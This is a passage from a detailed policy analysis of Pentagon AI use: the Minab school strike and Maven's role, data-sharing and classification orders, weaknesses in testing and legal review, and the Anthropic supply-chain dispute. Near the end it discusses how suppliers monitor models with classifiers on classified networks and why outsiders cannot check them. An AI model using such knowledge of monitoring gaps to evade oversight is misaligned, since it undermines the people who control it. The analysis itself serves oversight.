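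In this case the silo withheld information that was a reason not to strike, so it restrained nobody. The strike went ahead based on the remaining entry.

Another failure had little to do with missing data. Some databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", according to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's earlier reporting, places these warnings in the Pentagon's target-development platform. They would not have shown commanders that the building was a school, but they gave them a reason to check. Connecting an agent to every Pentagon database would not have helped if commanders had dismissed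 its warnings too.

People were also supposed to catch such errors. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual checks on a fixed target. Military lawyers scrutinize the target list, and reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can have software compare old and new satellite images. An optional process called target vetting tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. It is unclear whether anyone requested the image comparison or the vetting for this site.

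### What part Maven played

The first accounts largely cleared the software. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officials suspected ordinary human error and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had built up target lists over decades, and said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. In August, Kane and Chaudhry still thought the evidence pointed to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than "a discrete AI error".

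Reports since September describe a larger role for Maven. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, alongside flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. The headline goes further than those findings, since the officials listed people's reliance on AI as one cause of several. According to CCTV, some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to point out stale or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on targets. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes.

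The earlier and later accounts can be reconciled if analysts put the site on the list years before and Maven then recommended it from that list. An officer who saw the recommendation might have assumed that the entry had been checked. This is a reconstruction, and nobody has published the records that would confirm it.

CCTV reports that Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. That may be a fair description of a contract, but if users believed the product did identify flaws, those flaws may have gone unchecked. By November, the company had made civilian protection a focus of its pitch, according to Time's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Software is unlikely to protect civilians from a strike based on an old database entry unless someone makes it check the entry's age.

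Several reports describe the same unlinked note from 2019, which is fairly strong evidence that data sharing failed. Anonymous sources also give reasonable evidence that staff trusted Maven to do a check it did not do. No public account shows that Maven or the Claude model inside it misread an image of the school or invented the target, which would be a failure of the AI itself.

Maven's design may have made the misplaced trust more likely. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March that commanders no longer had to consult "eight or nine systems" because Maven combined everything in one view, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. An officer who opened each system separately would know if one was down, but on a single screen an unconnected source looks the same as one that has no new information.

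### What the Pentagon has not released

A general from outside Central Command led the independent investigation and gave the command a report in April. On May 19 the command's chief said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The findings were still unpublished in late October.

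After a notable strike, analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always review all the imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that, as of early July, the Pentagon had not asked the analysts to do so. But an American official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review and had taken longer because the failures went back years.

The sources also said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews about the data-sharing failure, although commanders were still launching strikes and could have used the information.

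Without the report, outsiders cannot tell whether the warnings about old intelligence appeared on Maven's screens, or whether Claude handled this target. In March, investigators did not fully understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. They have not said publicly whether they have since found out.

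### The data orders of 2021 and 2026

Seven weeks before the strike, Hegseth ordered the military to open its databases. The data section of his January Department of War memorandum largely repeats *Creating Data Advantage*, an order that Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, signed in May 2021. The five "data decrees" in Hicks's order required offices to share data widely, list it in catalogs and make it available to other systems through automated interfaces.

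Hegseth gave every military department and component 30 days to deliver its catalog of data, system interfaces and access methods at every classification level. He gave the under secretary for intelligence the same 30 days to set up ways to use intelligence data. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) may now direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. An office that refuses a CDAO request has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can fix the problem or take it to the deputy secretary.

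A catalog would mostly save time for the planning agent's developers. They could look up who holds the repair records and how to connect to them, but they would still need permission. The maintenance office would have seven days to justify a refusal if the CDAO asked on their behalf, but that deadline would not apply if the logistics staff asked directly. The order concerns the release of data, so it helps agents read data but does not give them write access, although a catalog of interfaces would show developers where to request it.

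The rule also doesn't require anyone to explain why an agent needed the data or to record what the agent did with it, even though an office has to explain a refusal.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published which offices delivered catalogs on time or how many refusals reached the under secretary. Hegseth had to repeat a five-year-old order, which suggests that many offices had not followed it. The 30-day deadline passed on February 8, twenty days before the strike on Minab, and the analyst's 2019 note still had not reached the target database. A catalog might have listed the tool that held the note, but somebody would still have had to connect that tool to the database.

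Stanley said that offices' data arrived quickly during the war, but Cohen's sources say that the Pentagon and Central Command increasingly use classification powers to restrict even basic planning details that the services used to share. Although Hegseth orders offices to remove restrictions on sharing data, one official told Cohen that he has himself resisted sharing information about the war with other parts of the military.

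### The Army's common data layer

The Army is trying to build data sharing into its software. On June 22, 2026, it announced a common data layer for NGC2, the command system whose prototype had let any authorized user open everything. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), Anduril leads the work, and Palantir provides part of the network that moves data between the cloud and units in the field. A third company, Raft, supplies registries of what data exists, tools to convert it between formats, and data federation, which lets a system query data where it is stored instead of copying it to one place.

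The 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions are adopting Anduril's data layer first. The 4th had been testing Anduril's version of the command system, while the 25th had been testing a rival version from Lockheed Martin, which now has to help install Anduril's layer there. Zach Kramer of Anduril hoped to finish the work in the 25th by the end of 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*, but neither Anduril nor the Army appears to have confirmed that it is done.

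An agent on such a layer could read a division's sensor reports, supply records and airspace data without a separate agreement for each. Write access matters more here than with a catalog, because the platform carries instructions as well as information. In exercises in May, the 25th Division linked sensors and airspace management to its fires systems, which direct artillery and missiles. The Army's announcement did not specify which applications may change records or send fire missions. Access rules for each application would have to replace the separation that the common layer removes.

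The layer would not have corrected the entry for Minab, because it joins the Army's own battlefield data, while the analyst's note and the target database belonged to the intelligence system.

### AI and classification decisions

On October 5, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot that could change what agents are allowed to read, even if databases stay separate. Lawrence reports that the pilot will use ACME, a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force, and begin with a small deployment within six months. In his memo, Feinberg blames current procedures for wrong classifications that trap "vital data in stovepipes". The Air Force has described classification as manual work with high error rates and frequent over-classification, and the Pentagon has a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages.

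If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials now make. That phrase could describe a library of human decisions or software that makes the decisions itself. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models it would use.

If ACME lowered a fuel report from secret to unclassified, agents on the unclassified network could read it without permission from any data owner. ACME would in effect be able to change the labels that limit every other agent.

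Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabeling and that most information is not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. He also warned that AI could make mistakes faster, and that an adversary could piece together items released separately, an old problem known as classification by compilation. The six months run until April 2027, so there is no record of results yet.

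### Whether joining databases removes a restraint or an error

Supporters of connecting databases have a good argument from Minab. Albergotti contends that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps could flag oddities for a person to review. Such a check needs only read access and raises a question for an officer to answer. It is hard to see why an agent should be denied access to a note that a target may be a school.

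The argument for joining databases is weaker as a forecast of fewer deaths. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the American military's early use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Better data can also lead a headquarters to work faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a staff approves 200 targets a day from separate databases and 2 percent are wrong, which makes 4 mistakes a day. After the databases are joined, only 0.5 percent are wrong, but the staff approves 1,000 a day, which makes 5 mistakes. More people are then hit by mistake, even though each target is less likely to be wrong. The slow, separate databases had crudely restrained the staff by limiting how many targets it could approve.

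An agent with write access to the target database could have corrected the school's entry in 2019. It could also have marked a real school as a barracks, and every command that used the database would have received the error. Letting agents only suggest changes would reduce that risk, but the 2019 note was also a proposed correction, and nobody acted on it. If agents produce thousands of proposals and the Pentagon has too few analysts to read them, the next important one could go unread for just as long.

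An easier improvement would be for agents to list what they could not reach. The planning agent might note in its draft that its truck data is six days old and that it has no access to repair records. An officer could then call the maintenance office before signing. This would keep the restraint and remove some of the danger. It would not work in every case, because the existence of a dataset in a special access program may itself be secret.

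### What strike reviews could record

Investigators could measure how often separate databases cause errors if every strike review recorded the same facts: which databases the targeting software had searched, which it could not reach, how old each item was, what warnings appeared, who dismissed them, and whether the software had proposed the target or only displayed it. Across a hundred mistaken strikes, they could then count the cases in which an unconnected system held a correction. If there were many, joining databases would remove a major source of error, but more data would help little if officers had usually dismissed a visible warning.

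Reviewing only mistaken strikes would miss cases where a silo helped, such as when an officer had to phone another office for a figure and learned that the target had changed. The Pentagon would also need to review a sample of rejected targets.

It could also run a test without waiting for more deaths. Evaluators could take several hundred old target entries whose true use is now known and give them to the same agent twice, first with the main database alone and then with the unconnected tools added. Officers would review both sets of recommendations under time pressure. This would show how many more schools and hospitals the agent caught with the extra data, and whether officers checked less carefully once they believed the agent had all the relevant data.

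## What other checks remain if the barriers fall?

If the Pentagon connects its databases and approves agents within weeks, any restraint the barriers provided will have to come from other rules and offices. The table shows what each one covers and its status in early December 2026.

| Check | What it covers | Does it bind? | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Yes, inside the Pentagon, which can rewrite it | The 2023 text; an update was due on September 3 |
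| Legal review and a commander's approval | Individual strikes | Yes, through the law of war and military doctrine | In use, but under heavy time pressure |
| Operational test office | Major programs and others on its oversight list | Yes, for those programs | Lost about half its staff in 2025 |
| Responsible AI office | Governance and testing procedures for AI | Mostly advisory | Short of staff |
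| Three bodies in the fiscal 2026 defense act | Evaluating and overseeing AI models | Yes, by statute | None existed in August |
| June 2026 presidential memorandum | All national security AI | Yes, for agencies, but nobody can sue over it | In force |
| Fiscal 2027 defense act | Human judgment over autonomous weapons and military AI, in the Senate draft | Not yet | Before Congress |
| Suppliers' usage terms | Whatever each contract covers | Only the parties to the contract | Weaker since the Anthropic dispute |

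### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone switches it on. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this requirement in urgent cases.

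The directive excludes systems that "are not weapon systems", so it doesn't cover the logistics staff's planning agent. It's less clear whether the exclusion applies to a targeting agent that proposes forty buildings to strike, from which an officer picks twelve. If the agent counts as staff software, it is excluded. If it counts as part of a weapon system, that system is only semi-autonomous, because an operator still selects the targets. Semi-autonomous weapons need testing and legal review but not the senior officials' approval. The agent therefore doesn't need that approval in either case, no matter how little attention the officer pays to the list.

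The directive has a better rule on changes than the security reviews do. It requires new senior approval for an autonomous weapon if changes to the weapon's algorithms, missions or targets take it outside what officials approved. A similar rule for staff software would catch the planning agent's move from writing summaries to drafting orders.

One of the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which the directive reprints, already points this way. It commits the department to AI with "explicit, well-defined uses" and to testing those uses throughout a system's life. Taken literally, that would mean testing the planning agent again before it drafted orders. The principle is also hard to reconcile with the hundreds of thousands of agents that users have built on GenAI.mil. Compliance is uneven even for weapons. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report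 shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials said that AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

The June presidential memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, although the deadline passed on September 3. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to ask Hegseth how the revision would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems", which the current text does not clearly cover. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an incident, so that an allied country would restrict American access to its bases.

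*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, calls for the update to cover software that selects targets as well as the drones and munitions that hit them. Its proposed definition would still apply only to agents that select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it would leave out an agent that draws up a target list for an officer to approve. Elsewhere the paper would include any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader. It also calls for experiments with autonomy to start now, so it isn't an attempt to slow the military down. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favors tightening the existing definitions, and objects that people routinely conflate terms such as "semi-autonomous weapons systems" and "agentic warfare".

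Even if the definition were widened, a later secretary could narrow it again, because the directive is internal policy. Rosen notes this legal status in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* and adds that militaries already use AI to generate targets in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, a use that falls below the threshold of lethal autonomy.

### Lawyers and commanders

Before a strike, American doctrine calls for positive identification of the target, an estimate of the harm to civilians weighed against military necessity, a legal review, and a commander's approval. These checks apply to the strike rather than the software, so they are the same whether an agent or an analyst proposed the target. They do not cover most staff work, such as deciding which unit gets fuel.

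The difficulty is time. Suppose a lawyer needs ten minutes per target, an invented figure. The number of lawyers who must be on duty at any moment is then the number of targets per hour, times ten, divided by 60. Kane and Chaudhry give three rates for Maven:

- About 1,000 targets in a day, as at the start of the war with Iran, would need 7 lawyers on duty around the clock.
- The 5,000 in a day that the Maven program says it has since reached would need 35.
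- The 1,000 decisions an hour that intelligence officials have set as a goal would need 167.

Commanders do not strike every target that Maven generates. The campaign's 13,000 strikes over 38 days average about 342 a day, which two or three lawyers on duty at all times could have reviewed at ten minutes each. The legal staff could plausibly have kept up over the whole campaign but fallen far behind on the busiest days.

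A headquarters can also keep up by shortening each review. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine, which reported that Israeli reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person flagged by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military disputes parts of that reporting. At 20 seconds each, six people could review 1,000 targets an hour, and every target would be recorded as approved by a person. Critics raised the same concern about speed at a hearing in Washington in September (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

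Operators can also defer to a system even when they have time to question it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews mistakenly shot down a British aircraft and a US Navy aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriots ran in a largely automatic mode, and a Defense Science Board task force found that operators had no way to question the sensor data. This is a worrying precedent for general-purpose models that change every few months, because the Patriot did one job and had been tested for decades.

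### The offices that test AI

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether major systems work in realistic conditions, independently of the people who buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office's staff roughly in half and gave it seven days to make the cuts. Kane and Chaudhry write that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose AI models. The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

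The Responsible AI office, part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, could take on some of this work. It began building clearer testing procedures in the spring of 2026, then lost staff to the resignation program and the return-to-office order.

Congress tried to fill the gap with the fiscal 2026 defense act, which became law on December 18, 2025. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy engineering officer, sets out the relevant sections. Section 1533 requires a team drawn from several offices, due by June 2026, to write department-wide standards for how well AI models must perform and how to test them. These standards would cover the capability evaluation that accreditation leaves out. Section 1534 requires sandboxes, and section 1535 requires a steering committee on the future of AI, which is probably the governance body that Kane and Chaudhry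 describe. As of August, none of the three existed, though all were due.

The services test some AI themselves, but Courtney finds no joint standard for what counts as enough evidence. Each service decides which statistical methods are valid, how large a sample it needs, and which attacks to simulate. If the Navy wanted to use an Air Force model that predicts engine failures, its testers would not even have to read the Air Force's results. This resembles the failure of reciprocity in security reviews, except that retesting might be useful here, because a model that works on aircraft engines may not work on ships' turbines.

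A Pentagon testing manual requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. The rule is sensible because a model can score well on examples it has already seen. However, Kane and Chaudhry report that the department relies on benchmarks that suppliers provide. A logistics staff that wanted independent evidence about its planning agent would probably have to produce it itself.

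### Orders from the president and Congress

The June presidential memorandum is the broadest of these checks because it covers all AI in national security, including software that only plans. It requires AI to be reliable and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what it does and correct it. It also orders a governance policy for AI in national security systems and, if Congress funds it, a test range. The memorandum replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum and the guidance under it, which had prohibited some uses of AI and required extra safeguards for others.

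Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum neither names an office to ensure that AI is reliable nor directs money to that work. It also gives agencies the same 120 days to speed up buying new models, start sharing data and models across networks, and submit test methods. Companies and commanders have strong reasons to press for faster purchases, but no comparable group is pressing for the test methods.

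A statute would be harder for the Pentagon to change. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act in June. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep human authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The Arms Control Association says the draft would write the directive's review process into law, require systems to let people intervene, and prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

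Two of the draft's less prominent provisions could do more for oversight of agents. One would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, which investigators would need to find out whether software proposed a target or only displayed it. The other would create a repository of failures and near misses. But the draft's requirements concern the use of force, so a staff could still let its planning agent choose who gets fuel. The requirements also were not law by December 8, the date of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a text that did not yet have a bill number.

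### The dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers can also set limits, as Anthropic tried to do. It won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and insisted on ruling out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Those restrictions conflicted with Hegseth's January order to allow "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused to drop them, he had the company designated a supply-chain risk. Rosen says the government had previously used the law behind that designation against suppliers linked to foreign adversaries, such as Huawei.

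The government argues that a company should not be able to veto a lawful operation or disable a tool in the middle of one. Commanders and elected officials, not company executives, answer for military decisions. The June memorandum made this position general policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable an AI system, or materially change it without the government's approval. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the Pentagon's testing but also see problems in leaving such decisions to private companies.

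Anthropic says that its Pentagon contracts never included either prohibited use, so by its account the restrictions took nothing away from the Pentagon. Rosen adds that existing law leaves significant gaps on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon could have ended the contract or looked for another supplier. Kane and Chaudhry think the government's claim to be the sole judge of appropriate use is weaker because the government cannot adequately check the tools itself. The government has a good argument that it should set the limits, but that is not evidence that it has set them.

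Courts have split over two designations that Anthropic challenged, which were made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by 2 to 1, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company sought a rehearing on October 13. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

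Anthropic's restrictions would have done little about autonomy creep even if the Pentagon had kept them. While the company was defending those restrictions, Claude was reportedly generating proposed targets in Iran, which they allowed because a person still approved each strike. An agent that ranks units by their need for fuel is even further from a fully autonomous weapon.

OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and tied its own limits to existing law and Pentagon policy. Tillipman points out that this leaves the government to interpret those limits. Any gap in the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons probably carries over into the contract too. If OpenAI objected to a particular use, a formal dispute could take months or years and would usually end in a payment rather than an order to stop the use.

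### What secrecy hides from outsiders

OpenAI's technical controls may be more useful than its contract. The company says its models run only in the cloud, it keeps control of monitoring, and staff with security clearances are involved. It also says it can run and update classifiers, which are programs that detect prohibited uses, to verify for itself that nobody crosses its limits. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection in the deal because it could stop misuse as it happens. OpenAI's description is also the best public evidence that a supplier can monitor its models on classified networks, but it comes from the company itself, and the full contract is not public.

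The June memorandum may have weakened this protection. If OpenAI updated a classifier and it began blocking a lawful request, the government could say a supplier had prevented it from using the system. Also, while a classifier might recognize a request to track an American citizen, it could not detect whether an officer had read a target list before approving it.

Anthropic appears to have seen less. Claude reached the classified networks through Palantir's Maven, so another company stood between Anthropic and the users. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school in Minab, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

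A supplier's cleared engineers may see more, but they cannot freely share it. An engineer who noticed officers approving every recommendation within seconds could not discuss classified details with the company's uncleared safety researchers or publish them. The people who know most about a model's weaknesses may therefore never learn how it fails in military use.

Independent testers also have to wait most of a year for a security clearance, and the models may change several times before it arrives. Independent testing is still possible despite the secrecy, since MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute already do classified evaluations. Kane and Chaudhry suggest funding both to test models on real operational data.

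The results could still stay secret. The June memorandum calls for a classified annex, and its test methods go to White House officials for review before publication "where appropriate". Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a list of images that fool a targeting model would help an enemy hide. An overall error rate would help an enemy far less, yet the latest public accuracy figures for Maven are from 2024. Obama's classification order forbids officials to classify information to conceal errors or avoid embarrassment, but people without access cannot tell when officials break this rule. The watchdog report that Eisner describes shows that auditors with access can still publish useful conclusions.

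Classification therefore limits what an agent can read, but it also keeps outsiders from checking the agent. The Pentagon's current reforms mostly open data to software and cleared users. Unless the Pentagon also gives independent testers access, the reforms could remove the limit on agents while outsiders remain unable to check them.

### Whether the Pentagon has used the time

The Pentagon had most of 2026 to prepare while it waited for ChatGPT, Grok and Agent Network. It did some useful work. Its August software guidance requires organizations to verify an AI capability's performance before deploying it, and a team has been working out how to judge workflows that use AI. But the directive's update is overdue, the main test office is smaller than it was in early 2025, and the new evaluation team had missed its deadline. On the public evidence, the Pentagon has used little of the delay to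 build better checks. Classified work or progress on these three since August could change that judgment.

A shortage of skilled people explains part of this, but priorities seem to matter too. The Pentagon replaced Claude throughout its classified networks in about seven months because its leaders insisted. It had almost six months to set up the evaluation team that Congress required but did not do so. Kane and Chaudhry propose making evaluation, along with staff, computing power and data, a pace-setting project with one leader, a budget and a monthly review by the under secretary. Evaluation would then get the same attention from senior leaders as Agent Network.
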